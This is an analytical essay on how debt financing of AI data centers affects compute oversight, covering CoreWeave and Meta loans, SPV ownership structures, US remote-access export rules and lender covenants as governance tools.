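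Weaker borrowers had to accept worse terms. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875% interest rate, and agreed to repay part of the debt in installments. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* called the sale one of the clearest signs that lower-rated borrowers were having trouble. 董, citing Morgan Stanley data, reports that all four high-yield data center bonds issued between July and CleanSpark's sale sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten.

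Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that by November some banks were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even those backed by Anthropic or Google. Lenders were testing whether projects could survive a recession and studying the conditions under which large customers could cut back or leave, which is the kind of scrutiny Jensen described.

The timing suggests that the banks' caution had little to do with any developer's plans. Two Reuters sources said attitudes had changed within days, after a sharp fall in technology shares and an election that made investors expect more oversight of data centers. Many lenders had also already lent as much as they wanted to. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centers had grown from 8% to 12% of commercial real estate lending in three years.

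### Did borrowers build less?

Tighter credit matters for oversight only if it leads companies to buy less hardware. Parekh (2026) reported in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that AI debt issuance worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But monthly totals depend heavily on a few large deals, and Goldman Sachs still expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026.

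CoreWeave is the best test because few large borrowers saw their costs rise so much. Bonds it sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A month later the company said it would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 at such yields. That same week it raised its revenue forecast, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), and it still planned up to $39 billion of capital spending for 2026.

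The company could do both because it had other sources of money. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Michael Intrator, and finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, explaining these on a call with investors. Loans tied to particular customer contracts can cover 70–100% of a project's capital cost. Customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, and CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion from customers in the next three months. *CoreWeave CEO says he can beat 15% bond yields* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that when CNBC asked Intrator why CoreWeave didn't buy back its bonds at a 15% yield, he answered, "I can deploy the capital at a higher rate of return."

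Another neocloud, Nebius, dropped a planned high-yield bond in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead. In both cases, funding from investors without a claim on particular assets became more expensive or harder to find, and the company turned to lenders or customers with a stronger claim. CoreWeave's owners kept building, like the owners with an SPV loan in the overhang example.

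High borrowing costs could still stop some projects. If a data center has to earn 12% and its developer borrows at close to 12%, little profit is left. 董 reports that some projects were near that point, but that no major deal had been withdrawn by the time CleanSpark sold its bonds. A fund manager at Manulife said many companies were racing to bring capacity online and considered the cost of borrowing secondary.

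### Is money what limits compute?

In August 2026, Epoch AI examined whether financing limits AI developers, using Anthropic as its test case. Outside lenders committed nearly $50 billion to Anthropic's building program, more than five times the company's annualized revenue when it announced the program. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be what limits the growth of frontier compute in the near term.

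It also predicts that borrowing will get easier. As Anthropic makes its payments, lenders will have a record to judge new deals by, and more institutions may be willing to lend. Investors lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's guarantee, which is some evidence that they already accept direct risk on Anthropic.

The case is good evidence that a fast-growing developer could borrow several times its revenue in early 2026, but weaker evidence about other companies and other times. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the six months to May, so later deals may have looked much safer to lenders than they would for an ordinary borrower. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, covered part of the risk on nearly all the debt, and other developers may not find such willing guarantors. A case study of a program that raised its money also cannot show how many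 other programs failed to raise theirs. Epoch AI published the study before lenders turned cautious in the autumn.

The conclusion is probably still right about the very near term, because other shortages limit developers. Epoch AI points out that sites with permits and a large grid connection are scarce, and Nvidia has said it cannot make chips fast enough. If one borrower fails to get a loan while chips are short, another company can buy the chips, so moderately tighter credit would change who owns the hardware more than how much of it exists.

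Epoch AI's evidence supports the claim that lenders weren't holding Anthropic back. Easy lending could still have made the company grow faster, and the evidence doesn't show whether it did.

### Competition as the explanation

People inside the AI companies attribute the pace of AI development to competition. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

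They wrote that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress, should that become necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They appealed to the government because of the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They did not blame lenders or investors.

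Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that experts saw a need for rules that bind all companies at once and a neutral way to verify compliance. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, paying off every developer's debts would change little.

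The signers know the companies well, but their statement is not neutral. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "They could just stop." Others suspect large developers of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Executives may also prefer to blame competitors for the pace rather than their own promises to investors. The statement was about how to slow down together, so its omission of debt is only weak evidence that debt doesn't matter.

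The behavior of the richest companies is better evidence. 董 compares capital spending of about $700 billion by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other hyperscalers in 2026 with the nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds they had sold during the year. These companies could fund much of their hardware themselves, yet they have expanded as aggressively as firms that rely on credit. If pressure from lenders were the main cause of the race, we would expect the companies that depend least on lenders to have been more cautious.

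The comparison is imperfect because Amazon and Microsoft build much of their capacity for customers, including frontier developers that may be paying with investors' money, and Google also rents compute to Anthropic. Meta is a clearer case because it trains its own models and uses most of its compute itself, but it relied on outside lenders for Hyperion. Even so, Google and Meta employees signed a statement about competitive pressure, and neither company needs a lender's permission to keep training.

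### How easy credit could speed up the race

Debt could still affect training if it lets more companies compete. Few companies can pay for a gigawatt of chips out of their profits. Lenders and guarantors allowed Anthropic to order that much while it was still much smaller than Google or Meta. Even if they never pressed Anthropic to train a stronger model, its rivals had another serious competitor to keep up with. A developer's lenders can therefore add to the pressure on other companies that have borrowed nothing.

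Having more developers also makes it harder to agree on a voluntary slowdown. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed slowdown, and one refusal is enough to prevent it, three developers would all accept about 73% of the time and six about 53%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but each additional developer could still refuse and is another company for governments to monitor.

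Easy credit helped Anthropic grow, but the company has also raised large sums by selling shares. Without the credit, it might have paid for much of the same hardware by selling more shares, though probably later and while giving up more of the company. The effect of lending on the race is the difference between those two paths, which nobody has measured.

Whether easy credit raises the total amount of compute also depends on how quickly suppliers can respond. Over a few months, when chips and powered sites are scarce, extra borrowing mostly lets one buyer outbid another. Over several years, more funded orders give suppliers a reason to build more factories, power connections and data centers, so the total is more likely to rise.

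The tightening of credit in late 2026 may eventually test this view. Large sites take years to build, so loans that lenders refuse in 2026 would reduce compute in 2028 and 2029 but have little effect on training runs already under way. Neoclouds and independent data center operators are the borrowers in most trouble, and if they drop out, the hyperscalers will have a larger share of the hardware. Governments would then have fewer owners to deal with, but lenders would have the least ability to restrain those owners.

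## The view that layered financing hides who controls the hardware

Having fewer owners to deal with would help governments only if the owner of a chip also controlled what it computes. In debt-financed data centers, the owner is often an SPV that plays no part in the computing. The former Indian central banker Gurumurthy argued in *Who Owes What and Whose Debt Is It?* (2025) that Meta keeps strategic control of Hyperion although an SPV owns it, and warned that chains of joint ventures and SPVs can obscure who would bear the losses. Officials overseeing compute could also identify every owner and lender of a cluster without learning who was training a model on it.

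### Five things that one owner used to combine

A company that buys chips with its own cash, installs them in its own building and trains its own model has five things at once:

- **Legal title**, or ownership of the hardware.
- **Physical custody**, which includes letting people into the hall and moving or unplugging a server.
- **Operation**, the daily work of running the machines, assigning them to customers and cutting customers off.
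- **Use**, meaning the choice of what the chips compute.
- **Financial risk**, the losses if the hardware stands idle or loses its value.

Debt-financed deals divide these among several companies:

| | CoreWeave's May 2026 loan | Anthropic's TPU racks | The Hyperion campus (without its chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | An SPV that CoreWeave owns | A vehicle funded by Apollo, Blackstone and others | A joint venture, 80% owned by Blue Owl's funds |
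| Physical custody | CoreWeave, in data center space it rents | Probably Fluidstack, which leases the buildings | Meta, as property manager |
| Operation | CoreWeave | Probably Anthropic and Fluidstack | Meta |
| Use | Two customers, whose names CoreWeave withheld | Anthropic | Meta |
| Financial risk | The lenders and CoreWeave | The lenders and Broadcom | The bondholders, Blue Owl's funds and Meta |

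The developer using the chips matters most for overseeing a training run, because only the developer knows what it is training, on what data and for how long. The operator knows the next most, since it can see how many chips a customer has, when they are busy and how much power they draw. It can also cut the customer off. A company with custody of the chips can let inspectors in to count them.

A company with only title or financial risk knows much less. Suppose an SPV owns the 100,000 GPUs of the example campus, each doing 10^15 calculations a second. Its managers could calculate from the purchase invoices that the cluster was able to pass the 10^26 reporting threshold in under two weeks. They could not tell whether it had spent that time on one training run or on answering millions of users.

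A rule aimed at owners would therefore require reports from a company that has little to report. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its interim threshold for clusters at 10^20 calculations a second in one data center, or about 100,000 of these GPUs. An SPV that bought that many would probably have had to file a report, even if it had no staff and had never dealt with the chips' users.

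Companies can also split ownership of a cluster that works as one machine. CoreWeave sets up a separate SPV for each loan, so which SPV owns a GPU depends on the loan that financed it, not on how the GPU is networked. If two SPVs each owned 60,000 GPUs in the same building, neither would reach a 100,000-GPU threshold, but one customer could train on all 120,000. Officials could avoid this problem by counting chips per building or per user. An SPV knows who its tenant is, so officials could also require it to name the tenant, whom they could then question.

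The US government now collects less information about which people own or control an American SPV. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report this to the Treasury. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), in August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted companies formed in the United States, and it plans to delete what Americans had already reported. This matters little for compute oversight, because the register covered a company's owners and not its tenants.

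### Whose balance sheet the SPV is on

Accountants have their own test of who controls an SPV. American accounting rules treat most single-purpose, thinly funded companies as "variable interest entities". As Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a company must consolidate such an SPV, meaning that it adds the SPV's assets and debts to its own accounts, if it meets two conditions:

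1. It directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's economic performance.
2. It has to absorb the SPV's losses, or has a right to its benefits, on a significant scale.

A company that meets only one condition keeps the SPV off its balance sheet and describes its involvement in a note.

Meta appears to meet the second condition at Hyperion, because it owns a fifth of the venture and could lose up to about $46 billion. The accounting treatment therefore depends on whether Meta directs the activities that matter most. Meta manages the construction and the property and will be the only tenant, but while it pays the agreed rent, how it runs the halls has little effect on what the venture earns. The venture's biggest uncertainty is what the campus will be worth if Meta leaves, so the decisions that matter most are how to re-let or sell it, and Meta cannot make those alone.

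That reasoning is open to challenge because Meta's guarantee leaves it with much of the risk that the campus loses value. Gurumurthy thought part of the debt could still return to Meta's books. If the contract let Meta choose the next tenant without its partner's consent, Meta might have to add more than $27 billion of debt to its balance sheet, even though the same people would be running the same computers for the same purpose. Consolidation shows investors which company should report a debt, but it is a poor guide to who is training a model.

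If partners share the important decisions, perhaps none of them will consolidate the SPV. Its debt then appears only in its own accounts, which it may not have to publish. Gurumurthy notes that Hyperion's bonds went to investors through a private placement, so the borrower did not have to publish the prospectus that an ordinary bond sale requires.

### Tracing Anthropic's TPUs

The TPU vehicle is a good test of how much an outsider can find out. Cape Fear Advisors, which analyzes companies' financial filings, pieced it together in July 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts.

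Broadcom disclosed the size of its guarantee, $29 billion, in its June quarterly report, though press reports had estimated it at $30–31 billion and described the exact limit as undisclosed. Accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could have to pay, before counting anything it might recover. In the same note, Broadcom explained what would trigger the guarantee and what it could do after a default.

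In the note, Broadcom called Anthropic "a customer" and Apollo "an investor partner". In April, Broadcom had told investors that Anthropic would get 3.5 gigawatts of TPU compute through it, but did not name the companies that would help finance it. The public announcement of the platform named Apollo, Blackstone and Anthropic. Google's part of the business is included in the $462.3 billion of future cloud revenue it had under contract, but is not listed separately. Apollo's insurance company lists its bonds by type, without naming borrowers.

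A reader who combines these documents can identify the user, the guarantor, the main investors and the approximate debt. But the financial trail that Cape Fear Advisors describes does not show which building holds the hardware. An official who wanted to see the racks would have to start again from the leases of developers such as TeraWulf and work out which chips went where.

Anthropic's other suppliers vary widely in how much they disclose. Cape Fear Advisors compared them in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*:

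| Supplier | The deal with Anthropic | What the supplier's own filings contain |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Reportedly up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt | Part of the total for future cloud revenue, with no name |
| Amazon | Reportedly near $100 billion | An "amended commercial arrangement", with no amount |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Anthropic's name, the price and the two data centers |
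| TeraWulf | About 401 megawatts for 20 years | Anthropic's name, the site in Hawesville, Kentucky, and delivery dates |
| CoreWeave | Reportedly $6.8 billion | Nothing, although CoreWeave announced the deal in a press release |

The largest deals are the hardest to see because companies only have to disclose what would matter to their own investors. The Kentucky lease, worth about $19 billion, could transform a company of TeraWulf's size, while Google can include a much bigger deal in a total without listing it separately. CoreWeave, though smaller than Google, still left Anthropic out of its filings, possibly because Anthropic's contract was worth only about 7% of the $104 billion backlog that CoreWeave reported in August.

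Even the detailed disclosures have gaps. TeraWulf named the tenant in Kentucky but not the company with investment-grade credit that it expects to support the rent. Broadcom did the opposite. The SpaceX filing gives the monthly payment, $1.25 billion, but not the number of chips. That amount would rent about 730,000 GPUs at the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, or about 340,000 at $5.

### Lien records, satellite images and databases

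An American lender that takes equipment as collateral normally also files a short public notice with the state in which the borrower was formed, so that other lenders know of its claim. Anyone can search for these notices by the borrower's name. They list the borrower and the lender or its agent, but the description of the collateral may be as brief as "all assets", and the notice usually omits the loan amount and the customer.

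These notices help someone who already knows the SPV's name. A search for CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC should lead to whoever represents its lenders, but nobody can start with a rack of GPUs and look up its owner. Buildings are easier to trace because counties keep land records by property, and these normally include any mortgage on a data center.

Satellite images let analysts see a new building, its cooling equipment and its substation, estimate how much power it can use, and follow construction month by month, regardless of who paid for it. The images don't show the lease or whether the hardware is used for training or inference. Analysts also have trouble assessing small clusters in shared buildings, where the cooling serves many tenants.

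Independent researchers combine these sources. Epoch AI, for example, builds its public database of the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Such a database is probably the best way for an outsider to link a site to the developer that uses it. The user's name is the least reliable information in it, because it often comes from announcements and press reports rather than anything visible at the site. Researchers concentrate on the largest campuses, because checking every rented hall would take far too long.

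None of these records reliably lists who is currently renting which chips. Operators have that information and can change a customer's allocation without filing anything.

### Neoclouds abroad and Chinese customers

Hidden control matters most to American policy when the chips are abroad. China cannot freely import the best American chips, so officials worry that Chinese companies will get the same compute in a third country, either by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary or by renting time on chips that someone else owns.

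Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that since November 2023 a seller has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. Many sellers were evidently unsure whether this rule still applied after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of Biden-era chip rules, and officials had to confirm on May 31, 2026 that it did. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) covered a claim that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If that is even roughly right, nobody needed a complicated SPV to get around the controls, because a subsidiary with a well-known Chinese parent was enough.

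Renting is harder to detect, and young neoclouds are adding a lot of rental capacity in Southeast Asia. Zankore launched in Indonesia in August 2026 with an $800 million investment led by the Qatari telecom company Ooredoo, alongside Nvidia, Nokia and the Indonesian operator Indosat, according to *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud* (Dina, 2026). A month later it arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs. *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026) lists the lenders as Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB, which are based in five different countries.

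Zankore has international owners, and its main shareholders and banks are publicly known. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its customers are all in the United States and are mainly financial technology companies, so it is not an example of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. It does show how quickly a new company can borrow enough to build a large cluster in a country that American officials consider risky. The first phase is 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 70,000 GPUs at the example campus's ratio. Zankore's customers could change while its shareholders and lenders stayed the same, and the ownership records would not reveal the change.

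### The American rules on remote access

For years, American export rules covered the shipping of chips but not their use over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls (not the Bank for International Settlements, also known as BIS). The bureau decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014.

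The government began to close the gap in 2026. In January it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but required the Chinese importer to check its customers and keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority the same month, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026).

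A much broader rule took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such customers after it has the chips, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs the license. Data centers that already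 had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Chip sellers and data centers must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries.

The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Zankore doesn't appear to qualify, and the new license requirement is one reason its loan stalled.

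Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount of compute as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

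990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 points

and the threshold is about 760 H100s. It is also a little over four racks of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which would draw about half a megawatt. A cluster of 760 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 calculations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. On a campus like Zankore's, Chinese companies could rent only about half of 1% of the compute before it applied.

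The threshold counts compute at one data center or at several that work as a single linked system. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,000 chips and might never reach it. Unconnected clusters are poorly suited to training one large model, but each can run finished models. The rule may therefore prevent large training runs better than it prevents inference.

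The bureau's rule covers owners, operators and anyone else who transfers the chips. That includes the companies most likely to know the customer, as well as those that took no part in the original sale, such as an SPV that acquires the hardware later. But a passive SPV may have trouble complying. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, like those of online shops and social media companies, so an owner with a Chinese customer needs to know what the customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is.

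Resellers are a harder problem than lenders. A data center in Johor, Malaysia, might rent GPUs to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a startup whose parent is in Shenzhen. The rule covers this indirect access only if the company needing the license has "knowledge" of it, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly probable. The data center's operator may see only the Singapore company's account. The startup would be just as hard to find if the hardware had been bought without debt.

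Some of these details may change, because the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster also thinks the rule's statements about whether past deals with Chinese customers were legal are contestable.

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it probably doesn't apply to chips that have never left the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies check their foreign customers, but had not adopted the proposal a year later. The proposed requirement came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 and did not depend on the Biden order he revoked in January 2025. An American neocloud may still check its customers to satisfy its lenders or protect itself.

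### Borrowers have to tell investors things that cash buyers don't

Outside financing can also make hardware easier to find. A company that pays for a cluster from its profits may report only total capital spending, while a borrower has to convince lenders, rating agencies and often public shareholders. CoreWeave published the loan agreement that describes how its SPVs hold chips and collect rent. Broadcom published a $29 billion figure because it had guaranteed someone else's debt. If Anthropic had bought the TPUs with its own cash, it would have had no public accounts to report them in until October.

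Public companies also face questions from regulators. In May 2026, Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its compute agreement with Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The letter became public in July. Officials who oversee AI had no equivalent way to ask Google for the terms of its deal with Anthropic.

Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings naming Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them Anthropic's own. Most came from investment funds that held a stake, so the count overstates how much the record reveals. But TeraWulf disclosed in a few pages the tenant, location, power capacity and delivery dates of a future data center more than a year before the first chips were due, which is more notice than most governments require.

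The reply is strongest for companies that sell shares or bonds to the public. Private lenders learn a great deal about a borrower but generally have to keep it confidential, and SPVs that borrow only from them may publish nothing. Companies disclose what affects their investors' money, so they don't have to report that a customer has switched from inference to training unless the rent changes.

Debt therefore compares less favorably with cash purchases when the tenant is unknown, as in CoreWeave's May loan. The public can read how that loan's lenders will be paid but not who uses the chips. With a self-funded Meta cluster, the public may know almost nothing about the money but can be fairly sure that Meta is the user. The records that borrowers create help in finding large sites, but it is still easiest to find out who is training at a site when a single owner uses its own chips.

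## The view that financing gives governments new means of oversight

Lenders can learn things about a cluster that the public can't. To protect their money, they count the racks, visit the building and refuse to pay for more hardware when something is wrong. Some researchers think governments could build on these practices to supervise AI.

### Lenders as gatekeepers

The law professor Reinier Kraakman described the general method in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is someone who can block another person's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should make gatekeepers responsible only under four conditions. Lenders to AI data centers meet some of them better than others:

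| Kraakman's condition | Lenders to AI data centers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary penalties don't deter serious misconduct | Plausible, since no developer could pay for the worst accidents |
| Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it | Mostly true, since lenders lose money when payments stop, whatever a model does to strangers |
| Gatekeepers can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks elsewhere | Doubtful, since a developer can try another lender or sell shares |
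| The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost | True for moving or selling chips, doubtful for what the chips compute |

Checking is cheaper when lenders share it. In *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984), the economist Douglas Diamond compared many lenders who each check a borrower with many lenders who appoint one monitor. If K is the cost of checking, m the number of lenders and D the cost of keeping the monitor honest, appointing one is cheaper when

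K + D < m × K

If 30 lenders each spent $200,000 a year inspecting a data center, they would spend $6 million in total. A single monitor acting for all of them would spend $200,000, so the lenders gain as long as ensuring that it does its job costs less than $5.8 million a year. Diamond's monitor is a bank that lends to many borrowers and owes its depositors fixed amounts, so it risks failing if it neglects its checks.

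GPU loans only partly fit this model. A Morgan Stanley company administers CoreWeave's May 2026 loan and can send inspectors, while an ordinary lender can do so only during an event of default. But an administrator doesn't have to own much of the loan, so it may lose little if it is careless. Investors can also trade the loan (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility*, 2026), and a lender who hears worrying news may find it easier to sell than to investigate.

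### What researchers ask of investors

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors should govern AI alongside regulators. They value an investment as

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × variability of returns)

Suppose a lender expects a 9% return on a loan, with a variability of 4 points and a risk aversion of 0.5. Adjusted for risk, that return is worth 7% to the lender. If audits and standard disclosures cut the variability to 2 points, it would be worth 8%, and the lender could charge a point less and be just as well off. On a $3.1 billion loan, that point is $31 million a year, which would pay for a lot of auditing.

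Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return formula counts only the investor's own gains and losses, leaving out harm to others unless the investor deliberately adds it. They also think investors become less averse to risk during AI booms, so investor discipline would be weakest when companies are building fastest. They don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

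Their example of investor pressure is BP, which they say disclosed more and moved toward renewable energy after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But the pressure came after BP had lost $105 billion of its market value. In February 2025 BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year, again under pressure from investors.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to ask every AI developer they invest in three questions: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. The funds would publish which companies had answered and vote their shares accordingly. Later, funds, insurers and cloud providers would make outside supervision a condition of providing money, insurance and compute. The supervisor could halt training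 runs above a stated size.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect contracts like these to "hold the willing" but think a law will be needed for unwilling developers. They are encouraged by the example of nineteenth-century New York, where banks examined one another through their clearing house and suspended or expelled those that failed, long before legal regulation replaced this system.

Loan officers aren't qualified to judge whether a model is safe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who volunteered for certification would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. If such bodies existed, a lender could ask for a certificate as it now asks for proof of insurance.

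### What GPU lenders already require

The covenants in CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement cover much of what an inspector would want to know:

| Subject | What the SPV promises | When a breach becomes a default |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | To send "the serial numbers with respect to the applicable racks" within 60 days of each draw | After 30 days without a fix |
| Reports | To report on installation every month and on operations every quarter | After 30 days without a fix |
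| Inspection | To let the administrator's representatives "visit and visually inspect" its records and properties | After 30 days without a fix |
| Permitted use | To sell compute only in connection with its main customer contracts | At once |
| Sales of chips | Not to sell GPU servers, even obsolete ones, with narrow exceptions | At once |
| Sanctions | Not to use the loan to finance business with people under sanctions | At once |
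| Other laws | To "comply with all laws, rules, regulations and orders of any Governmental Authority", with an exception for minor breaches | After 30 days without a fix |

CoreWeave pays for one inspection a year, and the administrator can ask for more. Private funds require similar terms. Blackstone and Magnetar led the 2024 loan, and CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) lists sections on inspections, serial numbers, and identity checks on the borrower and its owners.

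These promises protect the lenders' money, so they are weaker on matters that a regulator would care about. If a customer wants to transfer its contract to someone else, the lenders may be able to object, but only within five business days. For one type of replacement, the SPV doesn't need their consent if the new customer's credit is as good as the old one's. The covenants don't refer to training, inference or the size of a run.

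The covenants also don't mention export controls by name. Export controls fall under the general promise to obey the law, which excuses any breach that would not cause a "Material Adverse Effect", the usual term for serious damage to the business or its ability to repay. Lenders have good reason to be stricter. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that American export controls follow a GPU "in perpetuity", and that foreign data center operators may be liable for what their tenants, or their tenants' tenants, do. Lenders would also struggle to sell a chip that reached its data center illegally.

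### Adding AI law to loan covenants

Contract law already lets lenders and borrowers add compliance with AI law to these agreements without government action. For example, the SPV might promise that every customer above a certain size has filed the reports that AI law requires. Its existing promise to obey the law covers only the SPV and its property, while the European and Californian duties fall on developers.

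CoreWeave's agreement already requires the SPV to "make commercially reasonable efforts to cause all lessees" and other occupants to comply with environmental law. An AI clause could copy that wording. Lenders have also attached public-interest standards to data center debt. Applied Digital's *Credit and Guaranty Agreement*, for a February 2025 loan, names its bank as "Green Loan Coordinator", a role that usually means checking that a loan meets voluntary environmental standards.

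A clause like this is only as strong as the law it refers to, and in the United States it would have little to enforce beyond export controls and California's rules. Lenders would also hesitate to demand full repayment over a missing report, because that could bankrupt their borrower. A milder remedy is to withhold further money, as with the May loan, which CoreWeave could not draw on while a default was outstanding. Lenders can no longer do this once they have paid out the whole loan.

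Some green loans instead adjust the interest rate slightly. A change of 0.05 percentage points on $3.1 billion would be worth about $1.6 million a year, which is too little to influence a company that paid $536 million in net interest in one quarter.

### The Poseidon Principles

Ship finance is the best test of whether banks can take on a public goal through their loans. In June 2019 eleven banks adopted the Poseidon Principles, under which they report how the ships they finance compare with the climate goals of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Each bank asks its borrowers for fuel and distance data, works out each ship's emissions for the cargo capacity and distance involved, and compares the result with a target that falls every year:

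alignment = (actual emissions rate − target rate) ÷ target rate

A ship that emits 11 grams per tonne-mile against a target of 10 scores +10%. If a bank has lent $60 million against that ship and $40 million against one that scores −5%, its portfolio scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or +4%. The bank publishes only the portfolio score, so it doesn't reveal any borrower's data. The banks also agreed to write the data requirement into new loans.

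More than 30 lenders have since joined, and together they hold well over half of the world's ship finance. The principles got competing banks to collect the same data and publish comparable scores, but the evidence that they made ships cleaner is much weaker. Most portfolios missed the target in the first annual report, and on average they also missed the stricter target that followed the IMO's new goals in 2023. The principles don't require a bank to refuse a loan to a dirty ship, and Chinese leasing companies, which finance many of the world's ships, have mostly not joined.

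The banks could begin quickly because the IMO had already ordered large ships to record their fuel use from 2019, and other organizations checked the figures. A bank could report how many of its GPU loans serve customers with published safety plans, but it would have no comparable, independently checked record of training runs. Governments would have to require those records first, and lenders could then help to collect them.

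### Bank and insurance supervisors

Government officials can already see some of the lenders' information. Bank examiners have legal power to inspect a bank's loan files. CoreWeave's agreement lets lenders share the company's information with examiners and with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American states coordinate insurance supervision. Lenders don't have to warn CoreWeave before giving information to examiners. If a bank holds part of the loan, an examiner could ask to see the rack serial numbers and monthly installation reports.

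Regulators could also make certain loans more expensive for banks. A bank that must fund at least 10% of an ordinary $1 billion loan with its shareholders' money needs $100 million, but it needs $150 million if regulators count the loan as one and a half times as risky. They could reasonably do this for loans to data centers that might lose their customers by breaking the law.

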